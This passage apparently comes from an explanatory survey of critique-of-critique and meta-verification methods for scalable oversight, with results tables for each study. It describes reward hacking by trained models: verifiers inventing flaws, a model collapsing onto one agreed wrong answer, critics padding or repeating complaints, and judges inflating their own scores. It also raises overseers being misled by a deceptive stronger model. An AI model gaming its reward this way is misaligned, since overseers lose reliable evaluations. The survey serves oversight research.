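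They scored the result by *performance recovered*. The supervised model writes *N* answers to each problem, and the reward model picks the one it rates highest. Performance recovered is the share of problems on which that pick is right, divided by the share on which at least one of the *N* answers is right. If at least one answer is right on 80% of problems, and the reward model picks a right answer on 60% of all problems, performance recovered is 75%. A reward model that chose at random would still score above zero, because it would sometimes pick a right answer. If 40% of all the answers in this example were right, random choice would score 50%.

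With a 7B critic, higher-order critiques generally gave better results than lower-order ones when the supervised model was larger than the critic. When the critic was stronger, directly critiquing the outputs worked better. Tests with a 7B supervised model and critics of various sizes gave similar results. Wen and colleagues explain that a weak model's critiques may mislead a strong critic, while a strong model's critiques give a weak critic useful signals. They take the results as support for using recursive critique when people oversee stronger systems.

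The same results have a less encouraging explanation. In a longer chain, the supervised model does more of the judging. If the final verdict mostly reflects the ability of the model that wrote the chain, longer chains will help when the supervised model is stronger than the critic and hurt when it is weaker, even if the critic only goes along with what it reads. To rule this out, the researchers would need to train a reward model on the supervised model's own verdicts and show that adding the weak critic improves on them. They did not report this comparison, or one with a vote among several direct critiques.

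The distinction matters for oversight because the supervised models had no reason to mislead anyone and critiqued their own answers as well as they could. A weak critic that follows a strong, honest author will do well, but it will do badly if the author is trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

The format also prevented critics from rejecting both outputs or writing their own answer to the question. A C1 critic chose the better of two outputs, and a C2 critic chose the better of two C1s. If the final verdict came from the favored C1, a C2 could change the result only when the C1s had chosen different outputs.

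### One critique or sixteen votes

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, compared a critique of a critique with voting on a related task. They wanted to train a *process reward model*, which marks each step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect, without human marks or known answers. They therefore needed another model to produce the marks, and tested several ways of using computation for this.

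A 14B model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B verified them. In *step-level voting*, the verifier marked every solution 16 times and the researchers took the majority verdict on each step. In *outcome-level voting*, they took the majority verdict on whether the whole solution was correct and kept one marking that agreed with it. In *meta-critique*, the verifier marked the solution once, wrote a critique of its own marking and merged the two. That critique is a C2 because the marking is itself a critique. It covered missed mistakes as well as false complaints, so the verifier had to look at the solution again as well as check the errors it had reported.

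Rahman and colleagues trained a separate new 14B model on each method's marks and tested each model on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts had located any mistakes. The model had to find the earliest wrong step or report that there was none. The F1 score combines accuracy on faulty and sound solutions, so a model that flags an error in every solution scores badly. One version of each model gave only its marks, and another also explained them.

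| How the verifier produced the marks | Verifier calls per solution | F1, marks only | F1, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verification | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Meta-critique | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome-level voting | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome-level voting, then meta-critique | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step-level voting | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Single verification with the right answer in view | 1 | 66.4 | 63.2 |

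Meta-critique improved on a single verification by about 2 points, and step-level voting by 4 to 6. However, voting used more than five times as many calls, so meta-critique may have given more improvement per call. The researchers did not report results for a vote among three verifications, which would settle the question. Most of the benefit of voting usually comes from the first few votes, so a vote among three could well match meta-critique.

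Adding meta-critique to a vote hardly helped. It raised the score by 0.3 points for models that gave only marks and lowered it by 1.3 points for models that also explained their marks. The vote may already have removed the mistakes that meta-critique would catch.

All these scores come from models trained on the marks, so they test the marks only indirectly. As a more direct check, Rahman and colleagues marked 788 steps from 75 solutions by hand, without seeing the verifier's marks. Single verification agreed with the hand marks on 76% of steps, and step-level voting on 89%. They reported no agreement figure for meta-critique.

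A verifier that could see the right answer still did worse than step-level voting. The researchers attribute this to the verifier judging steps by the final result, so that it accepted flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in solutions that didn't. A second critic that knows only that a solution is wrong could make the same mistake and endorse a complaint about the wrong line.

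### Votes that repeat each other

The hand-marked steps also show how much the verifier repeated its own mistakes. If each verification judged about 76% of steps correctly and erred independently of the others, a majority of 16 would be right about 99% of the time. The majority actually agreed with the hand marks on 89% of steps. Some of the remaining disagreements may be the researchers' own errors, but most are probably steps that the verifier tends to get wrong however often it tries. More votes would not fix those, and neither would a critique by the same model unless criticising led it to notice something it had missed when marking.

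Critic models from other companies may not add much either, because they tend to make many of the same mistakes. Neither Wen et al. nor Rahman et al. tested whether such a critic would catch mistakes that a model's own C2s miss.

Shared mistakes waste labour in a vote, because several judges contribute the same wrong answer. In a chain, they can mislead a reader, who sees that several critics agree and may treat their agreement as evidence. A reader who knows that two C1s came from the same model should give the second much less weight than the first, but the protocol includes no instruction to do so.

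Training can make the problem much worse. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its answer matched the most common one among 16 of its own solutions. For a while, it improved about as fast as a model rewarded for answers known to be right. After 150 training steps its accuracy collapsed, because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward. Agreement among its solutions had been informative before training, but it no longer indicated that an answer was correct.

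### Advice from a weaker model

A weak critic may still be useful if a stronger model can decide what to do with its criticism. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The weak model could simply point out a missing condition or a special case that needed checking, without having to solve the problem or give a verdict.

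Microsoft's Phi-4 14B served as the strong model and its 3.8B version as the critic on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions. Another experiment paired Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with a 1.7B critic on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Test | Strong model alone, one attempt (%) | With a weak critic, one attempt (%) | Strong model alone, 16 attempts (%) | With a weak critic, 16 attempts (%) |
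|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51 | 51.99 | 83.84 | 90.40 |
| IFEval | 61.61 | 72.11 | 77.82 | 90.76 |
| AIME | 71.67 | 75.00 | 86.67 | 90.00 |

The columns for 16 attempts count a question as solved if any attempt is right, which favors methods that make answers more varied. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. The results for one attempt are more informative. The critic added about three questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond and two out of 60 on AIME, and the gain was large only on IFEval.

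Even there, the gain may come more from the second attempt than from the criticism. Jin and colleagues also reused critiques that had led the strong model to replace a right response with a wrong one, applying them to its other responses to the same question. The revisions still scored 68.29% with one attempt, compared with 61.61% without any critique. They did not test having the strong model reread and revise its response without a critique. When the task is to follow a list of explicit instructions, the model may mostly need a prompt to check its work again.

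Critique quality mattered more on GPQA. With 16 attempts, reusing critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one raised the score to 92.42%, while reusing harmful ones lowered it to 83.33%, slightly below the score without critiques. Jin and colleagues infer that good critiques also help with other answers. But a critique that names the right option would help with any answer to that question, even if it contained no useful reasoning.

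The researchers could tell good critiques from bad ones only because they had the answer key. An overseer without one would need a second critic to judge the critiques, so these results show how much a reliable second critic could help.

The same difficulty arises in their training method, *on-policy critique distillation*. The strong model writes answers, the weak model criticises them, and a filter keeps a critique only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. The strong model then learns to make the same word-by-word predictions without the critique as it does with it. The filter judges critiques, as a second critic would, but it has to check the revised answer against a known correct one. The method therefore does not yet apply to the tasks that motivate it, where nobody knows the right answer.

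Training raised average accuracy on IFEval from 61.60% to 68.69% by the last step. On 121 GPQA questions that Jin and colleagues had kept out of training, a smaller pair of models improved from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67% in the sixth of ten rounds, but fell back to 39.26% by the last, a net gain of about one question. The peak is the best of ten scores on the same questions, so it probably overstates the improvement.

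Criticising every answer can do harm even with a capable model. In *Knowing When to Critique*, Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that unregulated critique led models to change answers that were already sound. Their alternative uses four roles. The first writes an answer, the second assesses its validity but doesn't change it, the third criticises the answer in light of that assessment, and the fourth combines all three texts. All four are used on every question, but the amount of correction is meant to depend on how doubtful the answer seems.

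With this method, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 94.29% to 98.77% on TruthfulQA. A rival method, in which the model answers as several experts, scored 85.19% with the same model. A model judge graded the answers. Critique can therefore help a much stronger model than those Wen and colleagues tested, at least on TruthfulQA, where their models also gained most. On CIAR, a test of reasoning from counterfactual premises, the new method beat the rival by one question out of 50 with GPT-3.5.

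### Judging research proposals

Most of these experiments used problems with known answers, and a dispute about mathematics often comes down to one step. Many judgments that overseers care about cannot be settled that way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. A model chooses the better proposal in each pair, and its score is how often it agrees with experienced researchers. Baig and colleagues expect that automating safety research would require models to generate and evaluate research ideas that are hard to verify.

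The test has 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with its labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 pairs. Guessing would average 46 pairs, typically give or take about five, so the model probably did better than chance, but not by much.

Researchers reached that level of agreement after scoring the proposals, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. Baig and colleagues also kept only the labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence. The discussion resembles a critique of critiques, because each researcher heard objections to an assessment before giving a final one. It may have exposed mistakes, or the more persuasive researchers may have won the others over. Either would raise agreement, and nobody can check whether the labels are correct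 without carrying out the proposed research.

Models with this level of judgment would gain no more from a critique chain than from a majority vote. Suppose each C1 picks the better proposal 60% of the time, independently of the others, and a C2 author is also right 60% of the time when two C1s disagree. The C2s would then be right 64.8% of the time, the same as a majority vote among three C1s. To beat the vote, the C2 author must find it easier to choose between two critics than between the proposals. Baig and colleagues did not test that, and the models that Wen and colleagues tested had little success at choosing between their own critiques, even when the questions had right answers.

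## Training a critic with a second critic that checks its complaints

Most of the second critics in those experiments were general-purpose models not trained to judge critiques. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained one to judge critiques of mathematical proofs and used it to make the first critic's complaints more truthful. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this check *meta-verification* in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The first critic, called a verifier, also scores the proof, and the meta-verifier checks whether the flaws it reports exist and whether they justify its score. The verifier's analysis of a proof is a C1, and the meta-verifier's assessment of that analysis is a C2.

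### Full reward for invented flaws

Developers often train models in mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. This doesn't work for theorem proving, where the task is to write the argument, and models trained this way often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. Shao and colleagues wanted a verifier that could find faults in a proof without seeing a reference solution, so that they could use its scores as the reward for training a second model to write proofs.

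They collected 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics and had a model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap scores 0. The verifier reads the problem and the proof, lists the issues it finds, and predicts the score. If the experts gave the proof a score of *s* and the verifier predicts *s*′, the verifier earns

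format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|),

where "format" is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward does not depend on the content of the listed issues. A verifier can therefore get full reward by correctly guessing a weak proof's score, perhaps only from its style, and making up a flaw to match.

To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the first verifier's analyses as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained the meta-verifier to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier goes back to the proof and checks each reported defect. An analysis rates 0 if all its complaints are false and 0.5 if only some are. It also rates 0.5 if the complaints are real but it describes something inaccurately or gives a score that its own findings don't support. Otherwise it rates 1. The verifier's new reward is

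format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × the meta-verifier's rating.

Finally, they trained the verifier on both sets of expert ratings, so that one model could do both jobs.

### One proof and five critiques

Suppose line 2 of the short proof that *a* + *b* = 1 contains a sign error, reading *a*² − *b*² = *b* − *a* when the right side should be *a* − *b*. Line 3 continues as if line 2 were correct. The overall logic is sound, so the experts give the proof 0.5. The table shows what five analyses would earn with and without meta-verification.

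| What the verifier reports | Predicted score | Score term | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign error | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A division by zero in line 4, which is false | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The sign error, which it treats as fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

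The false complaint about line 4 earned full reward before and now earns nothing. In the last row, the verifier missed the sign error, but its analysis oddly still rates 1, because the meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no defects "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Only the experts' score lowers the reward. Missing the error therefore earns as much as finding it and adding one false complaint, and twice as much as finding it and exaggerating its importance.

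This could discourage a verifier from reporting small flaws. On a proof that deserves 0.5, reporting a single suspected flaw gets more reward on average than reporting none only if the suspicion is more than 50% likely to be right. The incentive to report nothing disappears on a proof with a fatal error, since a verifier that calls it perfect gets no reward.

Shao and colleagues also used the verifier to train the model that writes proofs. When they asked that model to assess its own proofs, it tended to rate them as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment, which the verifier checks for an accurate score and genuine complaints. If a proof is worth 0.5, a model that accurately reports the flaw receives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.62, while one that rates the proof as perfect receives 0.76 × 0.5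 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50. A model that repairs the flaw and correctly rates the new proof as sound receives 1, so it gains much more from repairing the flaw than from only reporting it.

### What meta-verification improved

On proofs set aside for validation, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier produced those ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise may come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. Shao and colleagues report no expert ratings of the final verifier's analyses, which would have shown how much the analyses improved.

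A verifier could also have raised its average rating by reporting fewer flaws, because a verifier that reports none always gets a rating of 1. The unchanged accuracy is some evidence against this, because a verifier that had stopped reporting flaws in flawed proofs would have given those proofs perfect scores, and its predictions would have got worse.

Meta-verification thus seems to have improved the verifier's reasons without improving its verdicts. Better reasons are still useful because the proof-writing model revises its work in response to reported flaws, and an invented flaw would lead it to change a correct part of the proof.

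The contest results are more striking but are weaker evidence about meta-verification. The system solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs.

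For each hard problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the highest-scoring proofs in response to their analyses, favoring analyses that reported flaws. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 analyses. The search had no separate step for judging the analyses, so meta-verification could affect the contest results only through the earlier training. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable system without meta-verification, so it is unclear how much of the success came from it rather than from the underlying model, the rest of the training, or the large search.

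Meta-verification also replaced some of the experts' work. As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find and experts took longer to score them. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof several times, then put every analysis that reported a flaw to a vote of several meta-assessments. If the votes upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis contained a real flaw, the proof received a 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

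They justified this by saying that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. They gave no measurements for either claim, or for their statement that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment. The first claim fits the experiment by Nie and colleagues, in which a model judged single proposed errors much better than whole solutions.

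### Checking complaints against human critiques

DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to judge on its own whether a reported flaw is real, whereas other researchers have given the second critic something like an answer key.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, marking the first fatal error in each proof, if there was one, and any minor errors before it. A meta-verifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared a verifier's complaints with the experts' notes, under instructions not to grade the proof again. Its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

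One of the proofs argues that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves that enclose a given area. The experts found a fatal error in step 9, which shows that only a circle could be the shortest curve but not that a shortest curve exists. They also found a minor sign error in step 5. A verifier scores 1 if it reports both errors and 0.75 if it reports only the one in step 9. If it reports only the one in step 5, it scores 0.5, because it rejected the proof but missed the main reason. If it accepts the proof, it scores 0.

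Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this reward penalises omissions directly. But it is more lenient about invented flaws, because a verifier that rejects a flawed proof for a false reason still gets 0.5.

Kong and colleagues trained two versions of a 35B model, one with this reward and one with a reward that depends only on the verdict, and tested both on 94 proofs kept out of training. The version rewarded only for verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs and accepted 65.5% of the valid ones. The version also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1% and accepted 66.1%. The test compared verdicts with expert labels, so the meta-verifier could not have inflated the gain.

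This is the most direct evidence that checking a critic's reasons also improves its verdicts, an improvement DeepSeek did not find. The evidence is still weak, because a gain of 4.8 points would amount to fewer than five proofs even if all 94 had been invalid. Other changes to the training helped more, especially adding correct proofs so that the verifier did not reject proofs too readily.

Scores on the same benchmark suggest how often models correctly reject a proof for a bad reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 73.3 on invalid proofs when only the verdict counted and 55.1 when the reason counted too. Across 11 models, the average drop was 12.3 points. Some of that drop may be unfair to the models, because when an expert overlooks a flaw, the meta-verifier generally treats a correct complaint about it as false.

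A critic that compares two responses can be right by luck even more easily, because a guess succeeds half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied such critics on a dataset in which people had both chosen a response and written critiques. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%. Gemini also judged whether each critique was flawed, by comparing it with the human ones.

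Wang and colleagues also tested whether a second critic needs that human reference. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and had three models classify them. The models judged the critiques unaided in one condition, and in another they compared each critique's main points with those in a human critique.

| Second critic | Right without a human critique (of 49) | Right with one (of 49) |
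|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 36 |

The sample is small, but the differences are large. GPT-5 mini did no better than chance when it judged critiques without a reference, which shows that a cheap general-purpose model may be useless as a second critic unless it has one. These models had no special training for the task, so the results may not apply to second critics that do, such as DeepSeek's meta-verifier.

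In training, a critic earned nothing for choosing the wrong response and 1 for choosing the right one, plus a bonus if its critique resembled the human critique. Wang and colleagues first based the bonus on *recall*, the share of the human's points that the critique covered, but critics learned to list as many complaints as possible. The researchers switched to the F1 score, which also accounts for *precision*, the share of the critic's own points that match the human's. After longer training, critics began repeating the same complaint, and the researchers had to tell the scoring model to check for repetition.

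Human critiques were available for only 36,255 of the 164,062 training examples. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the reward. They kept updating it because a fixed version became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. The same could have happened to any meta-verifier that stayed fixed while a verifier trained against it, which is another reason for caution about DeepSeek's 0.96.

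To measure what the bonus contributed, they trained a 7B critic with and without it and tested both on seven sets of human and verified preferences. They report average accuracy of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. However, the seven scores they list for the critic with the bonus average only 63.4%, so the gain is probably about 1.9 points, not 3.2. The critic with the bonus did better on all seven sets.

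Some later work also penalises omissions when it scores critiques against human ones. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a method that turns human critiques into lists of key points and checks whether a critic covers each correctly. If there are four key points, a critic that gets three right and omits the fourth has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, for an F1 score of 0.86. A critic that gets three right and misstates the fourth scores 0.75 on all three measures. An omission therefore lowers the F1 score, but by less than a misstatement does. Such scoring needs human judgments of critiques, which are scarce. *Counsel* (2026), a public collection of such judgments for tasks that AI agents perform, notes that many methods for training model judges still reward only the final verdict.

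With images, a critic can point at a fault instead of describing it. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to draw a box around the part of an image that doesn't match the instructions. A fixed rule measures how much the box overlaps with the correct one, so there is no model for the verifier to fool. This worked about as well as having a model compare written explanations.

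They also criticised multiplying the verdict reward by the meta-verification reward, as DeepSeek does. If the verdict is wrong, the product is zero, and the verifier gets no training signal about the quality of its explanation. On an image-checking benchmark, multiplying the rewards raised a 7B verifier's score from 0.650 to 0.661, while training on the two rewards separately raised it to 0.668. Both gains are measured against a model without the extra training, so they do not show what meta-verification adds to the same amount of training on verdicts alone.

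Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, reports the largest reduction in invented issues. CAPE is a method for training models to meet written requirements. When a simple rule can't check a requirement, such as that an argument be valid, a verifier checks it against a rubric. A meta-verifier looks for invented issues in the verifier's training examples, and Ball removes those examples or gives them less weight. The meta-verifier can also filter the issues that the finished verifier reports. According to Ball, verifiers invented issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% of the time with it.

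Ball does not state which dataset these figures come from, how many analyses they cover, or whether the unit is an analysis or a single complaint. It is also unclear who decided that an issue was invented. If the meta-verifier did, a large drop would be almost automatic, because removing every complaint it rejects leaves only complaints it accepts. The figures are therefore weak evidence, though a drop is plausible.

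### Why these methods stop at one extra level

None of these researchers reports testing a third critic to check the second. They had less need for one because people supplied the standard for the second critic. Experts rated the analyses that trained DeepSeek's meta-verifier, and the other researchers used notes and critiques written by people for comparison. To get more reliable meta-assessments, DeepSeek took a vote among several of them instead of adding a third critic.

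The second critics are also accurate enough that a third would have little to correct. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier agreed with experts on 96.7% of its assessments. If a third critic wrongly changed 1% of the correct assessments, it would have to fix more than 29% of the wrong ones to keep overall accuracy from falling.

That reasoning depends on having experts who can judge the work. Contest problems and doctoral exams are difficult, but mathematicians can mark them. If an AI system produced proofs that no expert could follow, nobody could write the notes or rate the analyses, and the second critic's accuracy would be in doubt.

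### Flaws the first critic never mentioned

Because such a second critic checks only the flaws the first one reported, it could have corrected only some of the errors that Kong and colleagues recorded. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A perfect second critic could have corrected these rejections, but not the 112 cases where GPT-5.5 accepted an invalid proof, because there was no complaint to check. It could therefore have fixed at most 46% of GPT-5.5's wrong verdicts. For the weaker 35B model, which rejected 17 valid proofs and accepted 251 invalid ones, the limit would have been 6%.

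Checking a critic's complaints can make the verdict worse. If the first critic rejects a bad proof for a false reason and the second critic correctly dismisses that reason, the only complaint against the proof is gone, and it passes.

A second critic can also look for errors the first one missed, as in Rahman and colleagues' meta-critique, but this repeats much of the first critic's work. The alternative is to use more first critics. Kong and colleagues had their verifier check each proof eight times and accepted the proof only if all eight checks passed. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. Extra first critics find more real flaws but also produce more false complaints, which a second critic can then remove. DeepSeek's automatic labelling combines extra first critics with a second critic in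 this way.

The combination works only if the first critic notices the flaw in at least one of its analyses. If it had an independent 10% chance of noticing the flaw in each analysis, it would miss the flaw in all of 16 analyses about 19% of the time, and in all of 64 analyses almost never. But one model's repeated analyses are not independent, so it could miss the same flaw in all of them. DeepSeek's procedure would then label the proof as fully correct and use it to train the next verifier, which would learn to accept proofs with that flaw.

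## Training a judge on its own audits

DeepSeek's second critic learned from experts' ratings what a sound critique looks like. Some researchers have tried to do without outside ratings. Their models judge a piece of work and then assess their own judgments, and that assessment is used as the training reward. This method needs neither experts nor a stronger model, so it could be used on any amount of work. But it lets a model raise its reward by rating its own judgments more generously.

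### One model in three roles

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, had Meta's Llama 3 8B answer prompts, judge its answers, and judge those judgments. In each round the model wrote seven responses to a prompt and judged each one 11 times, scoring it out of five. The researchers paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones and trained the model to make the better text in each pair more likely. To train the judging, they took the response whose scores varied most and had the model act as a *meta-judge*, comparing its judgments of that response two at a time in critiques of critiques (C2). The best and worst judgments formed another training pair.

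After four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades, had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without a meta-judge reached 35.5%. The researchers had tuned the model on responses ranked by people before the first round, so the results still depended partly on human judgment.

The extra 4 points may not have come from better judging. On 170 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had ranked, the final model agreed with GPT-4 57% of the time. The original Llama model agreed 56% of the time, and the version without a meta-judge 53%.

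The meta-judge came to favor judgments that gave higher scores, choosing them 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those preferences taught the judge to score higher, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which made it harder to tell good responses from better ones. The researchers trained the judging only in the first two rounds.

### An audit as the only reward

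Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) run a similar loop for up to 200 training steps in *RECURSE*. Their method, Recursive Self-Evaluation (RecurSE), trains a model to judge responses against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. For example, one prompt asks a counting question and requires every sentence of the answer to begin with "highway". The criteria include whether the answer follows that rule and whether it addresses the mathematics.

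In the first pass, the judge evaluates the same response eight times, each time writing its reasoning and a YES or NO for each criterion. In the second pass, a copy of the same model, called the checker, reviews the verdict on each criterion and scores each evaluation from 0 to 4, where 0 means that every verdict is wrong and 4 means that every verdict is right and the analysis is clear. This score is the only reward. After each training step, the researchers copy the judge's new weights into the checker, so any improvement in judging carries over to checking.

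Training depends only on how the eight evaluations' scores compare. The researchers subtract the group's average from each score and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If four evaluations score 4 and four score 2, the higher-scoring ones get +1 and the others get −1. If all eight score 3, the model learns nothing from them. The checker can therefore be too harsh or too lenient as long as it ranks the evaluations correctly.

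### How a shared format inflated the reward

At first, the checker also answered YES or NO for each criterion, and the reward was the share of YES answers. Liu and colleagues compared that design with the separate 0–4 score between steps 10 and 100.

| Checker's format | Share of YES verdicts | Reward, scaled from 0 to 1 | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO, like the judge | 0.730 → 0.791 | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.729 → 0.730 |
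| Separate score from 0 to 4 | 0.707 → 0.695 | 0.484 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.787 |

With the shared format, the reward rose by half and accuracy did not move. Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting the checker's score *S* into parts:

*S* = *aU* + *bB* + noise.

*U* is the true quality of the judge's reasoning, *B* is the model's general tendency to write YES, and *a* and *b* set how strongly each affects the score *S*. Because the judge and checker share weights, training that makes the judge write YES more often also makes the checker do so, and the checker's YES answers are the reward. In an invented example where *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and *U* is 0.6, raising *B* from 0.4 to 0.9 raises *S* from 0.50 to 0.75, although the reasoning is no better. If *b* were 0.1, the same change would add only 0.05.

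A separate number makes *b* smaller, because writing YES more often no longer directly raises the score. Liu and colleagues do not claim that it makes *b* zero, and they did not estimate either coefficient. In the new format, the checker also scored the whole evaluation, including its clarity, instead of separate criteria, and some of the improvement may have come from that change.

### The stopping index

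Even with a separate score, the checker may become less reliable as training goes on. To detect this, Liu and colleagues use 100 prompts with about 250 difficult criteria for which people have verified the correct verdicts. They never use these labels to compute the reward.

Let *A* be the share of the judge's verdicts on this set that are correct. The score an evaluation should get, *U*, is four times the share of its verdicts that are correct, so an evaluation with three of its four verdicts correct should get a 3. The checker's error, *e*, is the average gap between the score it gives and *U*, divided by 4 so that it lies between 0 and 1.

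Training compares evaluations, so the gap between two scores has to be right. For evaluations *i* and *j*,

|(*S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ) − (*U*ᵢ − *U*ⱼ)| / 4 ≤ |*S*ᵢ − *U*ᵢ| / 4 + |*S*ⱼ − *U*ⱼ| / 4.

Each term on the right averages *e*, so the average error in a comparison is at most 2*e*. Suppose two evaluations deserve 3 and 1. If the checker gives both a 2, each score is off by a quarter of the scale and the comparison is off by half of it, which is the worst case. If the checker gives them 4 and 2, each score is off by just as much, but the comparison is exactly right.

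Liu and colleagues add this bound to the judge's own error, 1 − *A*, divide by three, and subtract the result from 1:

*V* = 1 − [(1 − *A*) + 2*e*] / 3 = [*A* + 2(1 − *e*)] / 3.

They keep the model from around the step where *V* peaks, which was step 130 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. The judge's accuracy was then 0.737 and the checker's score differed from the deserved score by 1.03 points on average, so *e* = 1.03 / 4 ≈ 0.258 and *V* = (0.737 + 2 × 0.742) / 3 ≈ 0.74.

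| Step | Judge's accuracy, *A* | Checker's average miss, out of 4 | *e* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.608 | 1.64 | 0.410 | 0.60 |
| 130 | 0.737 | 1.03 | 0.258 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.759 | 1.32 | 0.330 | 0.70 |

The judge's accuracy was still rising at step 200, but *V* had fallen because the checker's error *e* had grown. The derivation justifies counting *e* twice, but adding the judge's error to that term is a design choice. Any weight on the checker's error between about 1.6 and 11 selects the same step.

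A more serious weakness is that *e* measures the size of the checker's misses, not whether it ranks evaluations correctly. A checker that gave every evaluation a 4 would provide no training signal, because all eight would tie. Its *e* would equal the average share of wrong verdicts per evaluation, which was about 0.22 at step 130. That is lower than the real checker's 0.258, so the constant checker would have had a higher *V*.

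Some of the early fall in *e* may also reflect better formatting, because the researchers give each unreadable output the largest possible error. The share of checker outputs with a readable score rose from 87% to 96% by step 130, which could account for up to 0.09 of the 0.15 fall. The researchers could use the same labels to measure how often the checker correctly ranks two evaluations of one response, which is closer to what training uses.

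### What the loop gained

On the monitored set, accuracy rose by 12.9 points for Qwen3.5 9B, 3.9 for Qwen3.6 27B and 5.2 for Google's Gemma 4 E4B. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because Liu and colleagues used the same set to choose which version to keep, and its criteria were hard for untrained models. They also ran four tests that they didn't use to make that choice. HealthBench checks medical answers against physicians' criteria, RubricBench asks which of two responses is better, and ProfBench covers expert tasks with about 29 criteria each. CheckEval measures how closely judgments of summaries correlate with people's ratings.

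Each cell gives the score before training, at the version they kept, and at the last step.

| Test | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored set (%) | 60.8 / 73.7 / 75.9 | 73.1 / 77.0 / 75.6 | 55.9 / 61.1 / 59.6 |
| HealthBench (%) | 82.5 / 85.9 / 82.9 | 85.5 / 86.6 / 86.5 | 82.8 / 86.5 / 85.6 |
| RubricBench (%) | 76.0 / 79.1 / 77.8 | 78.6 / 80.6 / 81.9 | 74.9 / 76.6 / 76.7 |
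| ProfBench (%) | 73.1 / 74.7 / 71.5 | 74.9 / 76.4 / 75.1 | 73.1 / 74.0 / 73.2 |
| CheckEval (correlation) | 0.422 / 0.441 / 0.345 | 0.521 / 0.548 / 0.548 | 0.442 / 0.466 / 0.463 |

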